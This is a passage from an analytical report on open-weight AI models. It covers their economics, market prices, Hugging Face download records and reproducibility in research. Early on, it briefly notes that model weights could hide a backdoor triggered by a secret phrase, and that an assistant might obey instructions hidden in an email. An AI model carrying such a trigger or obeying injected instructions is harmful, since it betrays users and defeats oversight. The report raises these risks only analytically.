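| Merging improvements | Tools combine separate edits and flag conflicts | Changes overlap throughout the model and can interfere |
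| Issuing patches | Often a few changed lines | Further training, with possible side effects |
| Maintainer | Volunteers, companies and foundations | Usually the company that trained the model |
| Cost of running | Often negligible | Computing power for every token |

The xz attacker had to hide the hostile code in unreadable files. A file of weights is entirely unreadable, so a developer could train a model to respond harmfully to a secret phrase and no one would notice by reading the file. Outsiders can still search for such behaviour by experiment, and white-box access gives them more ways to do so. The many-eyes argument therefore has to be modified for weights, because the number of skilled experimenters matters more than the number of readers. As with OpenSSL, access achieves little unless someone has the time and money to use it.

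Cumulative improvement is harder to reproduce with model weights. When one programmer speeds up a database and another fixes its date format, the project can usually accept both changes. But two teams that fine-tune the same model, one for law and the other for Swahili, may alter many of the same numbers. People can combine the two versions, for instance by adding both sets of changes to the original weights, and this often works for models with a common ancestor. However, they have to test the result to find out what it has lost, and the method does not generally work for models trained separately. The original developer also tends to train its next large model from scratch, so it may use outsiders' ideas and data but usually not their altered weights.

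A software flaw normally harms the person running the software, who therefore has every reason to install a patch. Some flaws in models are similar. For example, a company whose assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email will want a corrected version. But a user who is getting a model's help to make a weapon will keep the old copy. Anderson's theorem fails in that case because it depends on people removing the flaws they find. Swire's reasoning also changes, since the provider of a hosted model can install a fix for every customer at once, as an army can, and has less need to publish the flaw to reach defenders.

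Open models also depend more on one company for maintenance than open-source software does. If a software project's owner loses interest, others can take the code and continue, as they did with OpenSSL. Users of an abandoned model can keep fine-tuning it, but they cannot repeat its training without the data, the training code and a lot of money. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that without the data and code, the original developer's choices become everyone else's defaults. It also cites Mozilla figures showing that open models account for 20% of usage by tokens but only 4% of revenue, so the developers of popular open models may struggle to pay for their upkeep.

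Taboga's account of where profits go may fit AI even better than it fitted software, because a small firm could run a free web server on a machine it already owned but usually has to pay a host to run a large model. The open-source precedent applies directly to the programs that run the models, such as vLLM and llama.cpp. These are ordinary open-source software, so people can read the code, contribute from a laptop and merge their fixes.

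## Market records on prices and use

Sales records show that open-weight models sell for a small fraction of the price of closed ones, which fits the theory that competition among hosts keeps open-weight prices low. Customers still spend most of their money on closed models.

Most of these records come from routing platforms, which let a program use many companies' models through one account. The best known is OpenRouter, which publishes prices and token counts for each model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected OpenRouter's figures daily from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models over the whole period, and about eight times as much on average in the summer ($1.86 against $0.23 per million tokens). Weighted by use, open models scored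 about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions.

The number of sellers probably explains much of the price gap. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, but all five charged the same price.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) related the logarithm of price for 152 models to their scores on a composite benchmark index, whether their weights were open, and other features. The coefficient on openness was about −2, so an open model cost about 87% less than a closed model with the same score (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). Other versions of the calculation put the discount between 85% and 91%, and the paper's summary rounds it to 90%.

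Hosts of open models compete imperfectly, however. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same model often charged very different prices, and that some ran it five times as fast as others. A host that cut its price by 1% sold only about 1.1% more tokens. If customers regarded the hosts as interchangeable, far more of them would have switched to the cheaper one.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

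Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that cost more than an open model with a higher benchmark score. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, for example, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and coding (52% to 46%). Qwen3 cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more.

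They then calculated what customers would have paid if all the traffic of dominated models had gone to better open ones. Using four benchmarks and three rules for choosing the replacement, they found savings of 57% to 80% of OpenRouter's revenue, with a median of 70.6%. Applied to a market of $35.1 billion, this gives

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion a year.

The market figure is itself a projection. The investment firm Menlo Ventures used a survey to estimate spending of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, and Nagle and Yue extrapolated its growth to the full year. Two other ways of sizing the market give $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, so Nagle and Yue's estimates of the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. For all these estimates, they assume that OpenRouter, which has just under 1% of the market by their preferred estimate, is typical of the rest.

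The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Suppose a firm spends $2,000 a month on a closed model and could save 70%, or $1,400, by switching to an open one. If an engineer needs a month to rewrite and test the firm's prompts, at a cost of $15,000, the switch takes almost 11 months to pay for itself. By then the firm may want a different model. Demirer and colleagues report that none of the top ten models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed ten months earlier.

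A customer can also have good reason to prefer a model with lower benchmark scores. Benchmarks measure only some of what matters in daily use, and a small difference in reliability can outweigh a large difference in price. If a task takes 50,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 costs 10 cents and Qwen3 about 1 cent. If each failure costs $5 of an employee's time, Qwen3 loses its price advantage once it fails on two more tasks in every hundred than GPT-4.1 does. Some customers may not know about the cheaper model, but the price and benchmark data can't distinguish them from those with good reasons to stay.

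The simulation also keeps open models' prices fixed while moving most of the platform's spending to them, although hosts would probably charge more if they ran short of chips.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users would spend if open models disappeared and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This estimate is more relevant to what open weights add to a market that already has closed models. Spending would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, equivalent to $350 million to $1.23 billion across the whole market. The increase is small partly because few people used open models and partly because some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, were also cheap. Users could therefore save some of the $24.8 billion by moving to a cheaper closed model.

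This second calculation holds the prices of closed models fixed. If competition from open weights keeps Flash Lite cheap, the real benefit is larger. Nagle, who also co-wrote the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software, is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter. His smaller number is less helpful to the foundation's case than the one people usually quote.

### The rise of open models in 2026

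Open models gained ground quickly in 2026. Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes monthly figures from its routing service, AI Gateway. The table combines Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) and *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026), each of which covers the month before its date.

| Month of use | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
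|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

In July, open models accounted for 8.6% of spending and 36% of tokens, while closed models accounted for 91.4% of spending and 64% of tokens. The average open token therefore cost about one-sixth as much as the average closed one: (8.6 ÷ 36) ÷ (91.4 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.17. The same calculation for June gives about one-tenth. The gap narrowed because customers took up Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The latest models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai account for the entire increase in spending on open models.

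The average price of a token on the gateway fell by 13.6% in July. Vercel found that it would have been roughly flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the drop came from customers switching to cheaper models, some of them closed, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of the other providers. Vercel also noted that the price per token of closed frontier models rose by about 12% in June while open models gained share. Cheap open models evidently did little in those months to restrain prices at the top of the market.

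The shift was even larger on OpenRouter, where Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. Their traffic kept growing, and by July it was almost forty times its January 2025 level, but the market as a whole grew faster.

Open models appear to be much less common among ordinary businesses than on the routing platforms. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that only 3.6% of the American businesses on Ramp, a corporate spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models. This is a share of firms, not tokens, so a few heavy users could still account for a large volume.

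### Why routing platforms are unrepresentative

Developers join a routing platform to compare models and switch between them, which on Vercel's gateway takes a change to one line of code. Switching is harder for a bank that has signed a three-year contract and completed a security review. Large companies often buy directly from a closed laboratory or its cloud partner. Platform records omit those purchases, along with subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and the use of open models on people's own machines.

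The kind of work differs as well. Programming accounted for almost half of OpenRouter's recent tokens when Demirer and colleagues examined them, and a single popular tool can shift the totals. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model that was free in one widely used coding application. It took a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week. In Demirer and colleagues' chart of the market, open models fell from 45% of tokens in August to 25% in December.

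Even the historical figures are uncertain. Nagle and Yue put the open share on the same platform at 15% to 30% between May and September 2025, and Demirer and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that it stayed below 30%. Vercel's shares of volume and spending count only four developers that serve their own open models, which leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Vercel also values all use at list prices, so its figures do not reflect discounts for large customers.

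Nagle and Yue argue that these biases strengthen their conclusion, because if people who enjoy trying new models still favour closed ones, other customers probably favour them even more. This is plausible for API purchases, but it doesn't cover companies that host open models privately, whose use nobody measures. The price comparisons are more reliable than the market shares, because a host's advertised price doesn't depend on who uses the platform.

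### The search for a turning point in prices

None of this establishes that open weights made AI cheaper, because prices have fallen so steeply that many causes could be involved. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, eight to eleven months of general progress would lower costs as much as the six- to tenfold discount on open models.

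Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and looked for a date when they began to fall faster. Du used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after a given date fit the data better than a single line. The best dividing point was 1 May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005), with 16 prices before it and 44 after. Du concludes that competition then replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices, and mentions the release of DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model that cost $0.14 per million input tokens.

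The result is less certain than the p-value implies, because Du tested many dates and kept the one that gave the strongest result. Twenty independent tests at the 0.5% level would produce at least one false alarm almost 10% of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but the true chance must be above 0.5%. The test also pools cheap and expensive models. Du's 12 prices for flagship models start only in March 2024, so a change in the mix of models could look like a change in trend.

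Even if the break is real, it has more than one possible cause. In the same month, OpenAI, a closed laboratory, released GPT-4o and cut the price of GPT-4's level of performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens. OpenAI released the small GPT-4o-mini in July at $0.15, and Du finds a second, slightly weaker break that month.

OpenAI's main mid-range models do not show the acceleration. In Du's data, their price fell from $30 in March 2023 to $5 in May 2024 and $2 in April 2025. It halved about every five months before the supposed turning point and about every eight months after it. Customers as a whole may still have gained faster in the second period, because cheaper small models appeared then. But OpenAI was already cutting prices before DeepSeek put pressure on it.

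Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper chips. This estimate is a residual, the part of the fall that measured inputs don't explain, so it could also include shrinking profit margins. Openness may also have contributed to the efficiency gains, because DeepSeek published the design that made its models cheap to run, and competitors could learn from it. But they could have learned much of the same from a technical paper without the weights.

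Du also claims that each major open release triggers price cuts by closed competitors. Demirer and colleagues' records from 2023 to 2025 do not fit this claim well. The prices of most closed models never changed after launch, and their successors often cost the same. Weighted by use, the price of a closed model changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for an open one. Closed laboratories mostly competed by offering better models at the same price. Open models may have pushed them to do so sooner, but in price records this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

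### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two open models near the frontier had very different prices. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview, the nearest closed equivalent on reasoning, cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. Kimi K3 had no such price advantage in July 2026. The table gives Taboga's figures for K3 and some of its competitors, including the cost of running each on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a standard set of benchmarks.

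| Model | Weights | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3 used so many tokens that running the benchmarks cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was less than half as fast. The cheapest model in the table is Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI that was slightly less capable than K3. So publishing the weights does not by itself make a model cheap, at least while its developer is the main seller and chips are scarce.

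Investors also reacted differently to the two releases. In the days after R1 attracted attention, Nvidia's shares fell by 17.0%. Taboga thinks investors were responding to DeepSeek's low reported costs, which implied that the industry might need fewer chips. Around K3's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 4.6%, while those of two Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. If K3's release caused these falls, investors expected it to take business mainly from other open-weight developers.

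That is a big assumption, because company earnings came out during both periods, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the movements as descriptive rather than causal evidence.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields on long-term American government bonds rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release and fell by about as much around the typical closed one. A model's openness mattered more than its performance, and the results did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other open models. Investors may therefore expect open models to affect the economy differently from closed ones, for instance because more firms will borrow to build on them. But in some tests the rise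 around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, and bond yields don't directly measure the price of AI.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

The strongest evidence for an effect on closed developers comes from the weeks after K3's debut on 16 July 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and claimed that it cost less per task than K3, according to 鞭牛士's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. It did not change the price of Sol, the most capable of the three. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) links the cheaper models to customers leaving for Chinese alternatives.

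The timing is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that open competition caused the price war. The Chinese business site Caixin traces the price war to OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in late June, about three weeks before K3 came out (财新网's *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6 降价开启美国大模型价格战* (2026)). That order rules out K3 as the original cause, but not open competition in general, because cheap open models from DeepSeek and Z.ai were already on sale.

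OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). It had used GPT-5.6 to improve its own systems, and 江 (2026), in *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*, reports that this cut the cost of serving models by 20%. That is too little to explain the 80% cut in Luna's price. Work on Luna that used to cost a customer $1.00 now costs $0.20. To avoid a loss at that price after a 20% saving, OpenAI must have been able to do the work for $0.25 or less before it. So either at least three-quarters of the old price was margin, or Luna's costs fell by much more than 20%, or OpenAI now sells Luna at a loss.

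OpenAI probably gave up some margin, then, and the pattern of its price cuts suggests pressure from open models. The cuts were deepest at the cheap end of its range, where open models had gained most of their volume, and there were none at the top. OpenAI's chart compared Luna's cost per task with those of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it also included two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which OpenAI had reason to undercut too.

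Ramp's figures fit this second explanation better. The average price that American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the drop to price cuts and to customers choosing simpler models, and said OpenAI was winning business from Anthropic on price. Only 3.6% of Ramp's firms used open-source or Chinese models, so few had switched to one. Sellers may still have cut prices to keep customers from switching, which usage records would not show.

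The cuts then spread beyond the cheapest models. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, at most two-fifths of what GPT-5.6 Sol had cost. The new Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI again attributed the cuts to more efficient inference. OpenAI's finance chief had already said that the previous Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, so buyers could no longer assume that the cheapest model would be an open one.

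### Cheap suppliers and open licences

Many of the cheapest open models come from Chinese companies that compete fiercely with each other, and these companies might have charged little even if they had kept their weights private. DeepSeek set R1's famous price itself; it did not result from competition among hosts. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max costs less than the open K3 did at launch.

When Demirer and colleagues control for each model's developer in their regression, in effect comparing open and closed models from the same company, the open ones are still about 85% cheaper at equal measured ability, so low-cost Chinese developers cannot account for the whole discount. However, this comparison relies on the few companies that sell both kinds, and they often open their smaller models, which cost less to run.

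The licence also affects how far cheap Chinese models can spread. An American firm that refuses to send data to China can pay an American host to run an open Chinese model, so the model competes for customers that its developer could not reach directly. A cleaner test of how openness affects price would take a model that only its developer sold at first, and compare its price before and after it was released and other hosts began to sell it.

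## Download records on innovation and participation

Supporters of open weights expect outsiders to build new things on models they could not have trained themselves. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which hosted 2.96 million public models by August 2026, according to theCUBE Research. Its records show many people adapting models, but much of what they publish is the same model in another format, most of it has hardly any users, and relatively few companies train the originals.

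### How Hugging Face counts downloads and descendants

A model usually consists of several files, so counting every file would count one download many times. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the company counts only requests for certain "query files", by default a small settings file. According to a post on the company's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a program that only checks this file adds to the count, and someone who fetches only the weights may not be counted.

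Records of parentage depend on what uploaders declare. Someone who publishes a derivative model can name its parent in a tag and label the new model as one of four types:

- a fine-tune, which has had further training
- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works together with the parent
- a merge of two or more models
- a quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory

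A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop.

### Who makes the models that people download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Old models still distorted the counts because some software keeps downloading them automatically for tests, so for most comparisons the team counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

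Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%, even when Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of adapted models toward the original model's developer. Companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. The team also measured concentration by adding up the squares of all market shares, so that ten equal developers would score 0.1 and a monopoly would score 1. The score fell until 2024 and rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen became popular.

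The best evidence that an open release led to widespread innovation comes from image generation. After the open-weight model Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, models of its type rose from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year. Thousands of people published adapters and fine-tuned versions, many of them for particular artistic styles. Users of Midjourney, a closed competitor, could not do this because they did not have the weights.

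Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, or 0.15% of those on Hugging Face, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. They counted every model that ranked in the top 200 in any of 265 weeks. Hugging Face (2026) and the Open Source Initiative both overstate this concentration by attributing nearly half of all downloads to about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total. This widely repeated figure seems to come from the same study.

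Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations received more downloads than American ones for the first time. China's share depends heavily on how downloads are counted. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the study's public dashboard, which relies on less precise data. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked only about 1,500 prominent language models.

| Source | Downloads counted | Chinese share |
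|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All types of model created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% (United States 15.8%) |
| Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | Recent models, during 2025 | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | Prominent language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

Much of the gap comes from models that aren't tied to one country because individuals or international online groups released them. These models account for 57.6% of downloads in the first row, but Lambert and Brand mostly leave them out.

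Developers have also become less open about training data. Models with disclosed and publicly available data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025, while the share for models with no disclosure rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Part of this change arises because Longpre and colleagues judged a derivative only by the data its maker had added, so a quantized copy with no new data counted as undisclosed even if the original was fully documented. Quantized models' share of downloads rose by about 12 percentage points over the period, so they can explain at most about 12 points of the 33-point rise in non-disclosure.

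### How descendants differ from their parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025) used tags that identify each model's parent to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. They compared related models by the words in their metadata, the short structured description that lists a model's licence, languages and task. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Two fine-tunes of the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which means people who adapt a model tend to change its description in the same direction.

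A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases, and was usually more permissive when it did. Some of these changes probably break the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the agreement. Yet when the licence changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't contain these restrictions on use. Base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list only one or a few, most often English. A child's description is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have a description that contains the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

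These findings are based on models' labels, which may not match their behaviour. If a popular fine-tuning tool gives every model the same tags, sibling models will look alike even when their makers trained them for different purposes. A model may also still understand French even if its new description no longer mentions the language.

The models' family trees are more informative about invention. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links. By their figures, only about 21% start from a model that was already a fine-tune, and about 6% are at least three steps from the original. A few lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but in most cases someone adapts an original model and nobody builds on the result. Open-source programmers, by contrast, routinely add to each other's work.

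### New models and repackaged copies

IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantizations and only five had received new training. The other 128 models all descend from two of those five, and mostly from one of them.

Models derived from Alibaba's popular Qwen2.5 vary widely in originality. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter version on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. By May 2026 people had downloaded the result 24.7 million times, slightly more than Alibaba's own chat version of that size, according to Lambert and Brand. Another derivative is the chat version of a very small Qwen2.5 model, compressed to four bits per weight. It has no new abilities, yet it received 0.9% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for models created in the latest year.

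Copies like this help people take part, because many could not run the original. Together, three groups that specialise in repackaging received over 22% of those downloads. But a copy isn't a new invention, and totals of derivatives usually include copies. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). When Lambert and Brand excluded repackaged copies and models with five downloads or fewer, Qwen still accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, so its lead does not depend on copies.

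Most models attract little interest. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2.67 million models, then removed those less than six months old and those so small that they often contained no weights. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909, or 7%, had two or more likes. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

TheCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in August 2026. That implies about 426,000 models had at least 200, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier. Lifetime totals should not fall, so either the two counts follow different rules or Hugging Face has revised its data. Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reported that all-time counters had gone down, but nobody there could establish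 why.

### Products, companies and neglected languages

Examples of products are easier to find than measurements. Hugging Face says that Thinking Machines, an American startup, built its fine-tuning service Tinker entirely on open weights. This is a strong example because the company needed models it could alter. The code editors Cursor and VS Code are weaker examples because they also work with closed models. More than 30% of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but having an account doesn't show that a company has built a product with open models.

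Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists firms such as Mistral, Reflection and Poolside, and describes how companies in this field earn money by hosting models, adapting them for customers and selling agents. It acknowledges that investors have put far less into such firms than into OpenAI and Anthropic. That funding gap is poor evidence against innovation, because building on a model takes much less capital than training one at the frontier. A better test would be to count the startups founded or patents filed in fields where a strong open model suddenly became available, and compare them with similar fields that had only closed models.

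Bengio and colleagues count help for minority languages and low-resource regions among the benefits of open weights. The metadata offer limited support for this. Over 75% of the models that list any language include English, and the next most common, Chinese, appears in only 4.4%. But percentages are a poor measure of this benefit, because one good model can transform what is available in a language that had none, however many English models are released. Experiments are needed to show whether such a model works well.

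Some regions are clearly taking part. Models from Indian organisations received 0.9% of downloads over the whole period studied by Longpre and colleagues, but 3.4% when counting only models created in its last year. South Korea's government chose five national developers in 2025, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once in February 2026. But Korea has large technology companies, so its success is weak evidence of what poorer countries can do. The national figures also omit individuals, such as a student in Nairobi who publishes a Swahili model under her own name, because Longpre and colleagues recorded countries only for organisations to protect individuals' privacy.

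### Downloads compared with use

Automated tests and bots repeatedly download the same model, which inflates download counts, especially for small models. The counts also understate use in large deployments. For example, a bank may download a model from Hugging Face once and copy it to a thousand private servers.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads follow the same trends as other records of use. This is true of the shift from American to Chinese models, but much less so of individual developers. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, the second-highest total, although they had disappeared from OpenRouter's monthly list of the ten most-used open models by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2% of the tokens on that list within about a month of its release, with no comparable rise in downloads. Likes can't replace downloads as a measure, because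 Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two (0.36, where 1 is a perfect match).

A larger problem is that nobody can observe what people would have made without open weights. If a law firm fine-tunes a hosted model through OpenAI's API, the result never appears on a public platform, so closed models seem to have no derivatives. Without open weights, many of the fine-tunes on Hugging Face might have been made that way instead. Quantizations, merges and offline models could not have been, because people need the weights to make or run them. The records are therefore better evidence that openness lets people run and alter models for themselves than that it increases innovation overall.

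### Whether openness spreads influence or concentrates it

Critics worry that open weights extend the influence of a few large developers. When thousands of teams start from Qwen, Alibaba's decisions about training data, languages and refusals can carry over into products with other names. The Open Source Initiative argues that concentrated downloads worsen this problem, and the decline in disclosure makes those decisions harder to examine.

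Brookings replies that a market with only a handful of closed providers would concentrate power far more. The developer of an open model also has less control over its users, because they keep the weights they have downloaded. Its lead may not last either. Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023 and Meta's at 44% in August 2024, before Qwen overtook both.

The reply is convincing about control but less so about influence. All three leaders were companies with the money to train models from scratch, and Qwen had the largest share. Teams that want to inspect the choices built into the model they start from can use a fully open one, such as Ai2's Olmo, but few do. Ai2's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, about a tenth of what Qwen received in February alone.

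## Publications and replications in science

Open weights may help science in three ways. Researchers can rerun an old experiment on the same model, outsiders can check what a developer reports about it, and institutions that cannot afford to train such a model can still study it. The first argument is strong, although rerunning an experiment requires more than the saved model file. Outside checks are more limited because few developers publish their training data. The benefit to poorer institutions has not been well measured.

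### Hosted models that change or disappear

A provider can change a hosted model between two experiments, whereas a saved file of weights stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. When the researchers asked the same version a question twice, the answers disagreed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), so chance cannot explain a fall that large.

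The problem persists even though these models are no longer available. Providers promise not to change dated versions, but they can switch an undated model name to a new version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

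Providers also retire dated versions of their models. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to March 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of models whose history they could trace. In 41.6% of them, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Among closed models with a version history, the share was about 54% (3,715 of 6,936). A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Only 12.2% of the mentions were of open-weight models.

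Wolfrath and colleagues did not try to rerun any experiments, and they assumed that open-weight models are never retired. That assumption fails for researchers who rely on a host to run the models. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested open models through one commercial host in May and June 2026. By 17 August the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, and Sarkar concludes that nobody can now run the study as specified.

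This is true only of the service. One of the ten models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, takes up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a laboratory with one good graphics card can download it and repeat the tests. The laboratory still could not be sure of matching the original conditions, because Sarkar could not verify which weights the host was running. To get the full benefit of open weights, a researcher has to save the file and run it locally, or at least record exactly which file the host used.

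### Why identical weights give different outputs

A language model normally picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones, so its output varies between runs. Researchers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. Outputs can still differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

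The chips that run AI models add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together. Changing the order can cause a tiny difference in rounding. That difference can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that other people's requests can therefore change the answer to yours.

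Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four small open models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three of the 30 questions. The standard deviation was less than 2 points for two models that do not reason at length. Calculating with 32 bits instead of 16 removed the variation on this test but required more computing.

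Another remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order. A forum summary of Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with standard software and one after the change, though the model ran more slowly.

The choice of inference software can also change a model's benchmark score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four benchmarks, changing only the program that ran them. One model's score on school mathematics ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, but that was the extreme case. The median gap between the best and worst program was about 3 points, and the order of the models hardly ever changed. The researchers also examined 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that authors rarely say which program they used.

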